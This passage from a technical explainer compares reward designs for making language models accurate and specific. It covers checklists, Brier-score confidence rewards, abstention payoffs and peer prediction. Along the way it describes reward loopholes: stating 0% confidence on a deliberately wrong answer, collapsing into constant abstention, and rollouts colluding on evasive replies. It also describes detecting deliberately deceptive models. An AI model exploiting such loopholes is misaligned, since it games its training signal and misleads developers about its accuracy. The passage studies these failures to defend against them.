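A more promising approach is to list what the model can say correctly and reward it for including those points. Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) did this in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, they sampled eight responses to each question from the original model, split them into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and minor points from the supported claims and used the rest as a checklist for that question.

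The main reward combines three scores:

- recall, the share of the checklist that the answer covers correctly
- precision, the share of checklist points it mentions that it gets right
- truthfulness, a small model's estimate of how likely the answer's claims are to be true

Auxiliary rewards encourage general quality and correct format, and penalize answers that are too long. The general-quality score comes from a model of human preferences, so that score alone could change how much hedging the answers contain.

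In effect, the recall score measures whether the new answer contains what the model's earlier samples said. Rewarding this kind of agreement favours specific answers, and the Wikipedia check removes its main danger, which is rewarding invented details. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. Recall compares the number of supported facts with a target of 32, and the win rate comes from a separate set of questions.

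| Training | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Checklist scores only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| Half truthfulness, half checklist | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| Model's own estimate that its claims are true | 0.498 | 0.567 | 8.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone nearly halved recall, even with the auxiliary rewards. The mixed reward improved precision without losing facts. Its 94.6% win rate was against a base model with no chat training, which makes the result less impressive.

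The last row shows a comparison method that relies on the model's own judgement of its claims, so it bears directly on the worry about self-agreement. It led the model to make fewer claims, and recall on the questions used for the win rate fell from 0.614 to 0.232. But rewarding self-certainty, another internal signal, left recall on those questions almost unchanged (0.403 to 0.397), though in a different starting model.

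Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist limits the model to what it already knew. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took about 20 hours, but later training runs can reuse them. Once both are ready, scoring an answer needs no web searches.

### Rewarding stated confidence

The remedies so far push the model to say more or to say less. Another option is to let the model give its best specific answer and say how likely that answer is to be right. This only works if the model gets a higher reward for stating that probability honestly than for misstating it.

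A proper scoring rule does that. The best known is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right about the cinema.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
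| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The average penalty is lowest when the model states 40%, the true chance. Without the squaring, the average penalty for stating a chance q would be 0.4 + 0.2q, which is lowest when the model states 0%.

A calibration score alone has a loophole, since a model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and incur no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding a point for being right. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

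$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

If the model states its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p², which rises with p. The model should therefore pick the answer most likely to be right and state its confidence honestly. An answer with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.16, while a deliberately wrong answer earns zero.

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. With the logarithmic score, a calibrated answer that has a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.27, so a deliberate mistake at 0% confidence would get a higher reward. The same is true for any calibrated answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for scoring rules with bounded penalties, but the logarithmic score's penalties are unbounded.

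Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text, often with the evidence needed to answer removed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
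| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model rewarded only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model would get by always claiming 100% confidence and being right 63% of the time. Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated this error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about one point. On maths problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

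Responses were longer, at 249 tokens instead of 92, because the model reasoned about its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When the researchers told the trained model to skip this reasoning, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error was 0.09, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

On new tasks the model was still overconfident. It sometimes gave several incompatible answers to one question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%. A developer can check for this without labels. If a model gives "1923" at 70% in one sample and "1925" at 60% in another, at least one of those confidences is too high. But the developer shouldn't use this check as the reward, because a model that always stated 0% would pass.

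Stated confidence can also improve voting. Suppose a model answers "1923" in 40% of samples, with 30% confidence, and the correct "1925" in 30% of samples, with 60% confidence. Weighting each vote by its confidence gives "1923" a score of 0.12 and "1925" a score of 0.18, so the correct answer wins despite having fewer votes. In Damani and colleagues' tests, weighted voting was more accurate than ordinary voting.

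This method keeps answers specific only if the grader rejects vague ones. If the grader accepts "the 1920s", that answer earns the full reward of 1 at 100% confidence. The grader must also compare answers with the correct answer rather than the majority answer. Otherwise, a model that always says "1923" with 100% confidence gets a perfect score even if that is wrong. The reward uses only the confidence the model states as a number, so a developer who wants the answer's wording to express the same doubt has to check that separately.

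### Paying for "I don't know"

When an application needs a decision instead of a probability, the developer can score "I don't know" above a wrong answer but below a correct one. The main version of TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error.

In a majority vote, "I don't know" can win just by being the most common response. This reward fixes that flaw by making abstention more or less likely depending on how accurate the model is when it answers. Suppose that one of eight rollouts abstains, five are right and two are wrong. The average reward is 0.375, so the abstention scores below average and becomes less likely. If two are right and five are wrong, the average is −0.375, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely.

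Changing the reward for abstaining changes how likely an answer must be to be right before the model should give it. If abstaining earns r, answering is better when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r with Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG. The score in the last column is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer if the chance is above | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
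|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

They conclude that zero is the best value, but the score they use also gives abstentions zero, which favours that choice. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the last model scores 51.6 and the middle one 49.2. A developer should set the reward according to how much harm errors do in the application.

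The middle model seems to have abstained mostly when it should have. It abstained on 84.5% of a hard subset that almost no method could answer. The loss of right answers was larger without retrieved documents. Across four sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Training a model to imitate "I don't know" is riskier. One comparison method trained the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had never answered correctly in 256 attempts. After this training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of grade-school maths problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% for the original model. The model trained with TruthRL got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%.

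Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain every time or almost never. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". With c = 0.4, standard training on hard maths problems taught a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to abstain on every training question. In a maze task, the same kind of training led a model to almost never use the fallback at c = 0.1 and to always use it at 0.3 or above.

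This is the constant-answer problem again. Once nearly every rollout abstains, nearly every reward is the same and the update has little to work with. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise logarithms of two probabilities, that of succeeding and that of avoiding an error:

$$J=(1-c)\ln p_{\text{success}}+c\,\ln(1-p_{\text{error}})$$

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare. Suppose a model abstains 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and errs 1% of the time, with c = 0.4. In a simplified three-outcome calculation, the upward push on success is 0.006 under the ordinary objective and 0.594 under the logarithmic one, about a hundred times as strong. In practice, the stronger push occurs only when at least one rollout succeeds, so it can't help on questions the model never gets right.

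With the new objective, the small Qwen model succeeded on 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to follow an instruction about how cautious to be. Compared with always attempting an answer, its most cautious setting cut errors on AIME competition problems from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have abstained on roughly 73% of the problems, and nearly all of those answers would have been wrong.

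Arora and colleagues also compared their method with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, letting the model trained with that reward answer only when its stated confidence passed a threshold. Their method got more problems right at the same error rate, but the confidence-based method lets a user see the probability and choose the threshold later.

It isn't clear when the simpler reward is safe. TruthRL's scores are equivalent to c = 0.5, yet its models didn't collapse. One reason may be that Llama was already right on about half of the CRAG questions, so from the start, answering scored about as well as abstaining. But the run that gave 0.5 for abstaining, equivalent to c = 0.75, didn't collapse either. Developers should watch the abstention rate whichever objective they use.

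The timing of the checks matters too. Wang and colleagues found that a model's errors fell sharply in the first 40 steps while its accuracy barely moved. Accuracy rose only later, so a run that ends early may produce a model that has mainly learned to abstain. They also found that abstention can depend on the prompt. When half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if necessary, and the test prompts didn't, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions.

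### Paying for agreement that generic answers can't reach

All the confidence and abstention rewards need correct answers to score against, but peer prediction does not. Economists developed it to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. Its main idea is to subtract the agreement that would occur anyway.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe a simple mechanism by Dasgupta and Ghosh. Two participants earn a point if their reports on a shared task match and lose a point if their reports on different tasks match. To apply this to a language model, one could draw two samples for each of two questions, such as when a cinema opened and when a bridge opened.

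| Replies | Match on the same question | Match across questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Accounts differ" to both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "1923" and "1887", every time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "The 1920s" and "the 1880s", every time | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The all-purpose evasion now earns nothing, but the decades score as well as the years. (The full mechanism uses at least three tasks, taking the penalty from separate ones.)

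Using more questions and a logarithmic score removes the advantage of answering with a decade instead of a year. The logarithmic score measures how much more likely one sample becomes once another is known. Suppose the answers to a large set of questions are spread evenly over 100 years. If a model's samples for each question always agree, knowing one sample makes the other 100 times more likely when the model answers with years, but only 10 times more likely when it answers with decades, so years score higher.

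| The model | Matches minus chance matches | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same reply to everything | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives the right decade | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Knows the decade and guesses a year within it | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| Always gives the right year | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| Always gives the same wrong year for each question | 0.99 | 4.61 |

In the third row, seeing one guess at the year raises the probability of the other from 1% to 10%. With decades, the probability rises from 10% to 100%. Both increases are tenfold, so both answers score 2.30, the logarithm of ten. Subtracting chance matches would push this model toward decades, but under the logarithmic score it gains nothing by becoming vaguer or by inventing a year. A model that knows the year earns twice as much for giving it as for giving the decade. This is the best property of any label-free reward considered here. However,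 a consistent false belief also earns the full reward, as the last row shows.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) groups plain matching, the rule used in the ESP game, with the mechanisms that correct for chance agreement.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested the logarithmic version on language models. For each pair of answers, a separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target answer before and after seeing the source answer. The source earns

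$$\ln P(A_{\text{target}}\mid A_{\text{source}})-\ln P(A_{\text{target}})$$

Suppose the expert gives "It opened in 1925" a probability of 1% at first and 40% after reading another model's answer. The other model receives a reward of 3.69. If the target is instead "I don't know", and its probability rises from 30% to 60%, the other model receives only 0.69, because the expert already gave that reply a 30% probability.

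Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone has the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If prior beliefs differ, both results hold approximately when the pool of participants and experts is large and varied enough.

In the training experiment, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then recovered most of the loss. The expert model had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better for training than the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. In a separate evaluation, judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models five to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

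These results are encouraging, but they concern deception rather than vagueness. Training an ordinary Llama model this way changed its accuracy little, and the experiment didn't measure how specific its answers were. The method is also slower, taking 20 to 80 GPU hours for 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

Qiu and colleagues also leave the problem of collusion largely open. Their theorems deal with participants who each choose their own strategy, but when all the rollouts come from one model, a single update changes them all, so the same trick can easily spread to all of them. Shnayder and colleagues note a related warning from earlier work that participants may coordinate on an unintended signal. In the two-question version, "The cinema's opening is a fascinating story" would match on the cinema question but not match the reply about the bridge, so an evasion would earn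 a full point. The remedy proposed in that earlier work is to check a random fraction of answers against the truth.

### Choosing by the labels available

If most training questions have known answers, the reward should score the model's answers against them, and rewarding agreement is optional. For dates, a reasonable starting point is 1 for the correct year, 0.5 for the correct decade, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Long answers need a checklist of verified points and a relevance term, or the model will pad or shorten them. Where users can make use of a probability, the reward should also include the Brier score. The agreement reward is worth keeping only if the same training, run with and without it, shows that it improves consistency without making answers less specific.

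Developers with only a small labelled set should hold it back for checking. They should train the model on a rule that requires answers to contain the same information, take the majority answers from the original model so that they can't drift, and skip questions where the vote is close. They should regularly use the held-back set to measure forced accuracy, hedging on questions the model gets right, and specificity, and stop training when any of these starts to worsen. As with Con-RAG's KL penalty, they should choose settings using these checks rather than the training reward. If they have labels to spare, the best use is probably to mix some into the training as an accuracy term.

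If there are no labels, the safest choice is to vote over samples and leave the model unchanged. A developer who still wants to train should first try to label a hundred questions by hand, which is too few to settle a close case but enough to reveal a collapse. If that is impossible, a peer-prediction reward that uses answers from several different models is probably better than rewarding plain agreement, and the run should be short. The entailment test needs no labels and can show how many answers have become broader, but not whether the broadening was justified.
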